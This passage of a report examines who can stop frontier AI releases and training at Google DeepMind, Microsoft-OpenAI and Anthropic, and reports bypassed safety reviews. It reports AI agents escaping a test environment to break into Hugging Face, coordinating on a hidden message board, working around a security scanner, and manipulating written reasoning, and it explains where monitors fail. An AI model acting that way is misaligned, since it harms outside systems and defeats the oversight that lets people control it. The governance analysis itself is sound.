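Google has recently held back its most capable models for short periods. At the start of October 2026, it released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also chose to give the US government early access.

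The wider release came on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google followed the same pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave access only to selected cyber defenders and promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and improving the safeguards (Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It released Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

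These launches show that Google will accept a delay of about two weeks for safety reasons, even with a finished model and competitors close behind. They are weak evidence of the councils' power, because the accounts don't attribute the restrictions to any council. The RSC may have asked for them, or executives may have planned them from the start. The accounts also don't mention anyone at Google who wanted a wider release sooner and was overruled.

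### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a public document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international meetings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and be open about its risk assessments.

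Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming", an answer it had first given Fortune on 2 April. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google did not publish them because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, is a critic of the company, but its timeline dates each step.

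The six-page model card appeared on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager", Fortune reported. Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the final version was ready. According to PauseAI, the company added a mention of outside testers to the card on 28 April without naming them.

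Google did publish a longer report that summer. The public could already use the model, so the risks of misuse didn't depend on the "experimental" label, though Google had a reasonable argument that an early version doesn't need final paperwork. The label may also have affected approval. The framework in force that spring required an approved safety case before a model at a critical level became generally available, and an experimental release might not have counted as general availability.

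The dispute shows that Google could release a model before outsiders had any document to check, but it doesn't prove that Google skipped its safety tests or ignored a council. The company's reporting has since improved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and lists outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

### The test case at Google DeepMind

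In the test case, the outcome depends first on how dangerous the testers consider the model's help with a biological weapon. If they conclude that the model is below both weapons levels, the risk counts as acceptable under the framework. A worried RSC could still advise against the launch, but it would have to persuade the Launch Review forum.

If the model has reached the critical level, staff must write a safety case, and the governance function must accept it before the public release. If the RSC is the governance function for this model and finds the safeguards inadequate, the framework doesn't allow the release until the RSC accepts the case. If the Launch Review forum is the governance function, the RSC's objection is only advice, and the forum can still approve the release.

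The laboratory's chief executive disagrees with the objection, but the framework doesn't give the chief executive a role in the approval. It mentions escalation, so the dispute would probably go to more senior managers, perhaps at Google itself, who could side with either party. Outsiders don't know which people at Google DeepMind have to agree, whereas at Anthropic they know the two people but not what happens when those two disagree.

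The company might avoid the dispute by releasing the model on schedule to a small group, as it did with Argon and Carbon. This would preserve the chief executive's release date while letting the RSC keep the model from the general public. The framework allows this because reviewers may consider the size of a release. If the risk were that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the group would have to be different, perhaps approved laboratories instead of cyber defenders.

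If the safeguards didn't improve, a limited release would only postpone the dispute. By the tenth week, the pressure to open the model to everyone would have grown, and rivals might have released similar models, which would let the chief executive argue that the marginal risk was small. The RSC's chairs are also executives of the laboratory, and the framework gives them no fixed term or protection from replacement. If Google's leaders wanted the release by then and the council still refused, it would have no published right to stop them.

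## What could the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board block, and was it bypassed?

Unlike Google's councils, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) belonged to two companies, which could disagree with each other. The board reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before OpenAI or Microsoft released them. People inside OpenAI seem to have treated its approval as necessary, although Microsoft publicly promised only a review. In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, so one partner could evidently go ahead alone.

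### What the board reviewed

OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's cloud computers, and Microsoft built them into products such as the Bing search engine. A fault in one model could therefore reach the public through either company. The partners set up the Deployment Safety Board's process in 2021, before any regulation required one, as Microsoft (2023) noted in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit.

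A model went to the board when it reached a capability level that the two companies had agreed on. Staff from both companies then documented its risks and how they had identified, measured and addressed them. The documents covered attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also examined what the model could do, since developers don't always know this when they finish training a model.

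The trigger has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's framework, because a model can go unreviewed if the staff who test it underestimate it.

Microsoft also ran a later review of its own, in which OpenAI had no stated part.

| | DSB | Microsoft's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft |
| When | Before a model's first release or its use in further products | After the DSB's review, before a product's release |
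| What it examined | The model's capabilities and risks | How the model behaved inside the product, and whether the safeguards worked |
| Effect of an objection | Not stated | Not stated |

The second review made sense because a product can make a model safer or more dangerous. For example, Microsoft limited how many messages a user could exchange with Bing's chatbot in one session, because long conversations tended to drift. A reviewer who saw only the model couldn't have judged that limit. For difficult questions, Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

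A model that OpenAI released through ChatGPT would not have gone through Microsoft's product review, so the DSB was Microsoft's main formal opportunity to object to the release.

Microsoft's description of the DSB doesn't name the members, give the voting rules or explain who settled disagreements between the companies. A private contract may have specified these details.

### The test in India

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, which had reportedly replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies in the post were authentic, but found them similar to replies that users of the new Bing received in February 2023. Microsoft confirmed that month that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

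Semafor reported that Microsoft hadn't initially revealed that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. Futurism noted that the complaints from India came more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch, so Microsoft may have known about its faults in advance.

By early 2023, the public knew about the test but not which model Microsoft had used. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 until that March. When The New York Times later asked about the test, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that GPT-4 was involved, but Microsoft has since confirmed that it was.

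The fullest account of the test is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). They reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing without clearance from the DSB, and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam also places Microsoft's confirmation after the investigation appeared, but that timing is less certain than the confirmation itself because the newspaper was summarising other people's reporting.

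The confirmation that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 rules out what would have been Microsoft's best defence, that it used an older model and the DSB might have had nothing to review. GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable model and hadn't been released, and the people using it in India were members of the public.

Even a small trial exposes its users to faults the reviewers would have caught, and the users in this one didn't know they were trying an unreleased model. Microsoft could still argue that a limited trial is a sensible way to find faults before a wide launch. Its 2023 paper lists gradual release among the safety measures for Bing's chatbot and describes several rounds of testing before the "limited release preview". The complaints from India were about a rude and erratic chatbot, which is far less serious than help with a biological weapon.

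### How OpenAI's directors found out

Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it during the meeting. According to Madhyamam, the researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Accounts differ on whether Altman knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time, in which case Altman may have had nothing to report. But *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell the directors, which implies that he knew.

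It's also hard to see how OpenAI could have advised against a test its leaders hadn't heard of. Less senior staff may have given the advice, or it may have been about Bing's wider launch. Either way, Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's objection.

The test bypassed the Deployment Safety Board rather than overriding a refusal, so OpenAI's directors had no record of one to read. McCauley found out about the test because someone chose to tell her.

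The directors had other reasons to feel uninformed that winter. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Elon Musk's companies, and her testimony concerned OpenAI's directors, not the DSB. But it supports the view that OpenAI's managers didn't reliably tell the directors about launches, so the directors were poorly placed to notice if a model had missed its safety review.

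### The disputed GPT-4 approvals

That winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Farrow gave a similar account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the most controversial features hadn't been approved. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors in *Musk v. Altman* later heard from both Toner and McCauley. However, the details of the three enhancements come from journalists, so they are weaker evidence than sworn testimony about them would be.

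The DSB may have refused the two unapproved enhancements, it may still have been considering them, or OpenAI may never have submitted them. A refusal would be the best evidence that the DSB used its power, but neither account establishes one. The accounts also don't show that OpenAI released either enhancement without approval. The episode is therefore evidence that Altman misinformed the directors about the DSB's decisions, but not that OpenAI bypassed the DSB.

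Altman may have made an honest mistake. He could have mistaken a favourable comment in a long discussion for a decision, or remembered that the board had cleared GPT-4 and assumed that this covered its features. But an assessment of GPT-4 did not necessarily cover every feature. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's safety problems and safeguards, excluded images and custom fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a customer trains the model further on chosen examples, which can change how it behaves. Someone who read the card and concluded that GPT-4 was safe enough would have learned little about a fine-tuned version.

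Whatever the reason for Altman's statement, the directors had less protection than they thought. They were relying on the DSB to examine the risky features and believed it had approved all three. They learned otherwise only because Toner asked for the documents and the DSB had kept records.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The best evidence about the DSB comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, whose recorded testimony was played in court on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

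The model appears to have been GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a memo to the independent directors shortly before they dismissed Altman that month. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the DSB.

In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever under oath about that section. Sutskever said that Murati had given him the information and that he hadn't spoken to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed sending it there.

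His answers weaken the memo as evidence, but not Murati's testimony. Sutskever was repeating what she had told him, so the two aren't independent witnesses. Murati testified under oath about her own conversation with Altman, though her answer depends partly on her understanding of what the lawyers had said.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, which might give her a reason to criticise Altman. But according to Khaleej Times, she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to explain his dismissal more fully. That makes it harder to see her account as part of a campaign against him.

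According to Bloomberg Government, OpenAI's broader answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor. That may be true, but Musk's motives don't show whether Altman's statement to Murati was accurate.

Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman gave her a false reason why GPT-4 Turbo could skip a review, but not the broader claim that OpenAI released the model without one. If she had believed him and acted on it, the DSB might never have learned that anyone had considered whether the model needed a review.

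### Did a release need the board's approval?

These episodes help fill the gap in Microsoft's description. OpenAI's staff probably understood that a model or feature within the DSB's remit needed its approval. Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved the GPT-4 enhancements, which would have been an odd reassurance if the DSB only offered comments. An executive also wouldn't need the lawyers' clearance to skip an optional review.

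Much less is known about whether Microsoft had the same understanding. Microsoft's paper describes both companies as using the process, but the test in India went ahead without clearance. Some people at Microsoft may not have thought a small trial needed clearance, or may have known it did and gone ahead anyway.

The strength of any approval right would also have depended on the DSB's voting rules. If both companies had to agree, each could veto the other's releases, but if each had the final say over its own products, the DSB could only advise.

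One director heads both the Navy and Department of Energy halves of Naval Reactors, so the two halves can't reach different decisions about the same reactor. Microsoft and OpenAI could have set up the DSB similarly by giving one chair the power to refuse a release for both companies, but there is no sign that they did.

### Who decides what needs a review?

In the Indian case, Microsoft could have called the deployment a test rather than a release. In the Turbo case, Altman allegedly relied on a legal opinion that a model was exempt. A company can use either argument to deny the safety board's right to review a model without having to claim that the model is safe.

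Such a claim can be reasonable, because engineers change a product many times a month and a board that had to approve every minor fix would soon be overwhelmed. GPT-4 Turbo was a version of a model that the DSB had already reviewed, so someone at OpenAI could have argued in good faith that it posed no new risk. But a cheaper model may attract many more users, and an updated one may have new abilities. Deciding whether such differences matter is part of the safety judgement the board was there to make.

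The problem is worse if the person who wants the release also decides whether it needs a review. Even a sincere person can tend to find exemptions in the week before a launch. The lawyers are a partial check because they don't run the product, but they can judge only what a rule means, not whether a new model can help someone make a weapon.

One remedy is to let the safety body decide whether doubtful cases fall within its remit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has this right, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar one. A cautious body might keep extending its remit, but a company can limit this risk by requiring the body to decide quickly whether a review is needed.

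That remedy works only if the body knows about the release. If nobody had told the DSB about the Indian test, it couldn't have ruled that the test needed a review. It would have needed either its own staff in the product teams or an automatic notice whenever someone outside the two companies gained access to a new model. Naval Reactors has staff in the shipyards, who can learn about a repair without relying on an admiral to report it.

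### Does the board still exist?

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again in April 2026. It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. The 2023 paper described a process that the companies expected "to evolve over time", so they may have replaced the board, merged it with other reviews or let it lapse.

*AI Safety Can't Wait*, which Microsoft published in December 2026, has a section on how the company is expanding its own testing, but none of the paper's headings mentions a joint board with OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists, because the paper is mainly about public policy. Microsoft argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, alongside the companies' own tests and independent assessments. Unlike both members of the DSB, a government tester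 would have no sales to lose from a delay.

There is also no firm evidence that Microsoft now runs a board of the same name without OpenAI. If it does, Microsoft's managers could use the board to keep a model out of Microsoft's own products, but the board would have no evident authority over what OpenAI released through ChatGPT. OpenAI would also lose its formal say over how Microsoft used OpenAI's models.

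Both companies would still have some safety review. Microsoft had a separate product review in 2023, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since gained the power to halt releases. But the committee's agreement with California binds OpenAI, not Microsoft. If Microsoft already has a model, the committee's power to stop its public release may depend on the licence between the two companies.

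### The test case with the partners divided

Suppose the Deployment Safety Board still works as Microsoft described it in 2023, and a finished model is due for release in a week. Both companies submit the model for review in good faith. They read the same evidence that a persistent user can get the model to help with a biological weapon, but only one company finds the safeguards inadequate.

If OpenAI wants to release a model and Microsoft objects, the outcome depends on the board's unpublished voting rule. If both companies must agree, the objection delays the release. If not, Microsoft can keep the model out of Bing, but OpenAI can still offer it through ChatGPT. Microsoft could threaten to cut off OpenAI's cloud computing, but this would damage its own investment and probably lead to a lawsuit, so it's an unlikely response to one launch. Microsoft might do better to take its evidence to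 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release.

If Microsoft wants to release the model but hasn't yet received it, OpenAI can object and refuse to hand it over, unless their contract requires it to. If Microsoft already has the model, OpenAI is in roughly the position it was in before the Indian test, when it reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI could sue if the contract gives it a veto, but it would have only a few days to persuade a judge, and it would be suing one of its largest investors.

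In either version, the dispute would probably move from the DSB to the two chief executives within days. They could agree to stronger filters or a smaller release. Unlike the board's members, they would also have the authority to trade the safety question against something unrelated, such as the price of computing. By the tenth week, the partner that wanted the release would have had time to look for a reading of the contract that let it go ahead alone.

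The DSB may have no decision to enforce if Microsoft and OpenAI disagree. At Naval Reactors, by contrast, if the Navy Secretary wants to remove the director and the Energy Secretary doesn't, the director stays and the director's refusal remains in force.

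## Who can stop a model during training, testing or internal use?

Most of the reviews described so far happen when a company is about to release a model, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened earlier, during testing. At that stage, on-call staff at OpenAI have the clearest power to stop work. Since August 2026, the company has expected them to pause activity that sets off its most serious alarms, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But no published rule at OpenAI or Anthropic clearly lets a safety body keep the work stopped if senior managers want to restart it.

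### What OpenAI's staff decided before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the work on at least three earlier occasions. In late May, while the company was training new research models, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI hasn't described any decision to stop the training then. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders who handled the next emergency, in July, didn't know about the message board.

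On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

OpenAI hasn't named these staff or explained their reasoning. The test required models to attack software, so the staff may have thought the activity was a normal part of the test. It's unclear whether they could have stopped it themselves. "Advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff "determined" that the test could continue.

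Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed a shared server. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. They rebuilt the server, fixed the weaknesses they had found and told the software's developer about the flaw. OpenAI says cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July but doesn't identify who approved the restart.

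By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. The restart therefore mattered at least as much as the advice in June. The responders had stopped the tests for about two days, but the tests began again before the responders understood what the agents were doing.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to stop the running tests, and on 20 July they realised OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the break-in. The company then blocked the test entirely. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of other models derived from it.

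So OpenAI could stop work quickly once its staff recognised an emergency. The company has acknowledged that some of the early signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but it hasn't explained whether the people who saw those signs had the authority to act on them.

Outside reviewers didn't settle this either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The June decision to let the test continue fell outside that period.

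### The part played by the SAG and the SSC

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appear in OpenAI's account only after the break-in. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the SSC was overseeing the investigation and receiving regular briefings on the emergency controls. A week later, the company promised to go over the findings with both bodies after the investigation.

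Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. The committee might have had no reason to intervene. It can halt a release, but nobody was proposing one, and its part-time members depend on the company to tell them about problems during a test.

The SAG was closer to the work, but it mainly reviews reports that staff write after running tests. A warning during a test can go to security engineers without appearing in a report to the SAG. In the Navy, by contrast, a captain has to report a serious reactor problem straight to the director.

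### The pauses in August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each project before letting it resume. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller experiments.

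According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whatever its release plans, so it had a reason to act well before a release.

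OpenAI wrote that the security work had substantially delayed its research, and many Astra projects stayed on hold until they could meet the new standard. But OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after describing it as still on hold, according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI's announcements of the pause and the hold use "we" and don't name the person or committee that made either decision. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke at the briefing for reporters (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). His presence suggests that senior researchers supported the pause, but he may have been explaining someone else's decision. In September OpenAI wrote that "people" decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). The company meant that AI didn't make these decisions, so the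 phrase doesn't identify which people did.

A second pause followed within weeks. In September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had also stopped using its most advanced models internally. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of the test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

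In June, staff let a test continue despite clear signs of trouble. In September, the company stopped training over an escape it had already contained. This is good evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to halt work, but weaker evidence of a safety body's power, because the managers who wanted the models trained may have agreed to the pause at once.

### Is the 30-minute rule a stop-work right?

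Under OpenAI's new rule, automated monitors examine a running model's actions, its internal activity and any reasoning it writes out. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams can also end the experiment.

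OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. If the teams then use their full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. That would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents took several days to get from the internet to the company's servers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had since improved the monitors on this kind of behaviour.

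The rule also requires on-call staff to have a good reason to let a flagged test continue, whereas in June the test continued because they saw no need to stop it. The June alarm was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if the alarm had counted as one of the most serious kind. It is uncertain whether it would have, because it came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool and in August OpenAI was still working out which behaviour belonged at which level of severity.

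For the first few hours, the paged teams have a stop-work right to halt an activity already under way, and nothing in OpenAI's description requires them to ask a manager first. OpenAI expects them to use this right, so a junior engineer who shuts down an expensive experiment can point to the rule instead of defending a personal judgement. Naval Reactors has a similar standing rule for sailors and shipyard workers.

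It's much less clear what happens after the pause. Suppose a security engineer stops a test, and the head of the research project believes the agents were only doing what the test required. The engineer has the better argument during the first half-hour, because the teams can't conclusively dismiss the alarm. The next morning, a senior manager might side with the researcher and order a restart. No published rule gives the engineer a right to refuse or requires the disagreement to go to the SAG or the SSC. The director of Naval Reactors writes the rules for operating a reactor and also has the authority to keep it shut down.

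OpenAI recognised this gap in its August technical report, where it promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending dangerous activity and for "approving restoration", meaning the decision to start again. The promise suggests that not everyone understood these rights in July.

The rule also applies only when there is an alarm. A researcher who thinks a model is becoming too capable to train safely, but has no specific incident to cite, can't use the rule to stop the training run. OpenAI's leadership still makes that decision.

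The alarms may become less reliable. Pachocki has warned that the company's ability to rely on models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", according to Kahn. Some models can manipulate that reasoning, and some can finish complicated tasks without writing any. The monitors' other two sources, models' actions and internal activity, should partly make up for this. But METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a trial review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, Reuters reported. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

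OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A company short of computing power could free some up by monitoring fewer projects. The on-call teams would then receive fewer alarms, even though their authority had not been reduced.

OpenAI wants severe alarms to eventually shut down an experiment automatically. It is already working on a way to end tests if the paged staff don't respond. Automatic shutdown would remove the risk that a tired engineer makes the wrong decision at night, but people would still have to set the level that triggers it and decide when to restart.

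### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure that summer, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic counted four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real.

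Anthropic's testers apparently believed, mistakenly, that the models couldn't reach anyone else's computers. This made any power to halt the tests much less useful, because the testers had little reason to stop. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff saw warning signs and let the work continue.

Anthropic hasn't made clear who could have halted those tests. Presumably the staff running the tests could have switched them off. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has the right to approve "relevant" development decisions, which might include a plan for dangerous tests. But the RSO's six listed duties don't include stopping a test under way.

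The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Because the institute was running the tests, its staff were in the best position to stop them. A company's safety officer may not know what a model is doing in an outside laboratory.

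After their own incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI said they were pausing some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also paused training. Anthropic did not, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic could reasonably respond to a configuration mistake in a few tests by improving its test environments rather than halting training. But in its own assessment, Anthropic also found fault with the models' behaviour, which better test environments wouldn't correct.

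Outsiders know less about Anthropic's plans for such emergencies than about OpenAI's. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing their models. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, while Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, according to the design company ZURB. A company with a low grade might still have good internal rules but keep them private for legal reasons. A lawyer quoted in the same account pointed out that a company may face a claim for deceptive marketing if it publishes a very specific promise and breaks it.

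### How the policies treat internal use

During internal deployment, employees use a model for real work, often to write code or run experiments, and the model may have access to the company's systems. The companies' policies cover this stage unevenly.

| Policy | What it covers before a public release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Internal use, and the development of models at the Critical level | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the SAG |
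| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Very little, as it mainly concerns external deployment | Mostly not applicable |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | "Relevant" development decisions, and some internal models through Risk Reports | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Some high-risk internal uses, for automated AI research and loss of control | An unnamed "governance function" |

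On paper, Anthropic's RSO has the strongest right of any company safety body to stop a model during training, testing or internal use. The RSO could refuse to approve a new training run, although it is uncertain whether the chief executive could override the refusal. OpenAI's SSC oversees safety practices in both development and release, but its explicit power to halt applies to releases.

California can penalise OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, that document omits the Preparedness Framework's promise to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore break the commitment that matters most during training without incurring those penalties.

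European rules may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that the European Union's reporting requirements might not apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity, because OpenAI used it only internally.

There are reasons to regulate internal use more lightly. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, and its employees are less likely than anonymous customers to ask for help with a weapon. Companies also train many experimental versions that they soon discard, so fully reviewing each one would take a lot of time. But internal models may be more capable than anything the public can use, and they may run without the safeguards the company adds for customers. This was true of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

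Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August, Anthropic staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called Model 2, an internal model, one of many exploratory versions. The August Risk Report covered it, but those reports come out months apart, and employees can come to depend on a model in the meantime. An RSO who then wanted to withdraw it would have to interrupt much of the company's work.

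A company can withdraw a model from its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing the internal deployment of a new model after several incidents. In one, the model deliberately worked around a security scanner and wrote in its comments that it was doing so. OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards to assess whole sequences of actions instead of each step separately. By November it also listed close monitoring among its safeguards for internal use.

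### Employees who think the strongest models are unsafe

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Its more than two dozen sources described models far more powerful than the public versions and said some had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests.

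According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, staff were debating three responses. The companies could keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group of customers, or stop training more powerful models.

OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and said that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back (Mills). The point about internal models is a serious objection to the staff's first option. OpenAI meant to keep its research model internal, but the model still reached Hugging Face. A company that stopped releasing its strongest models but kept using them would also move its most dangerous work to the stage where its safety bodies have the least power.

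More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but both companies have thousands of employees, and anonymous sources can't show how common the view is. There was an earlier sign of it in September, when Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic researcher as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The researcher thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If senior staff really are the most worried, a pause might not need a veto, because the people who can order a pause may already want one.

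Ordinary employees have no decision rights over training. At both companies they can report a suspected breach of the safety policy, but a company can train a frightening model without breaching that policy. Their main power is to refuse to do the work or to resign, and either would have more effect if many did it together.

Anthropic announced a pause six days after the Axios report. The pause applied to general releases, so it didn't by itself require the company to stop training new advanced models or using them internally.

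## Can a company rewrite or ignore its safety body's powers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each rewrite the policy that governs their safety bodies without government permission. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more protection because OpenAI promised California's attorney general that it would keep the committee's powers. Only Congress can change the law that sets the Naval Reactors director's powers.

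### Who can change each policy

| Policy | Who can change it | Notice | Must the safety body agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect | The RSO probably must, as joint proposer; the LTBT need not |
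| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI promises a review at least once a year | Apparently not, since the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises |
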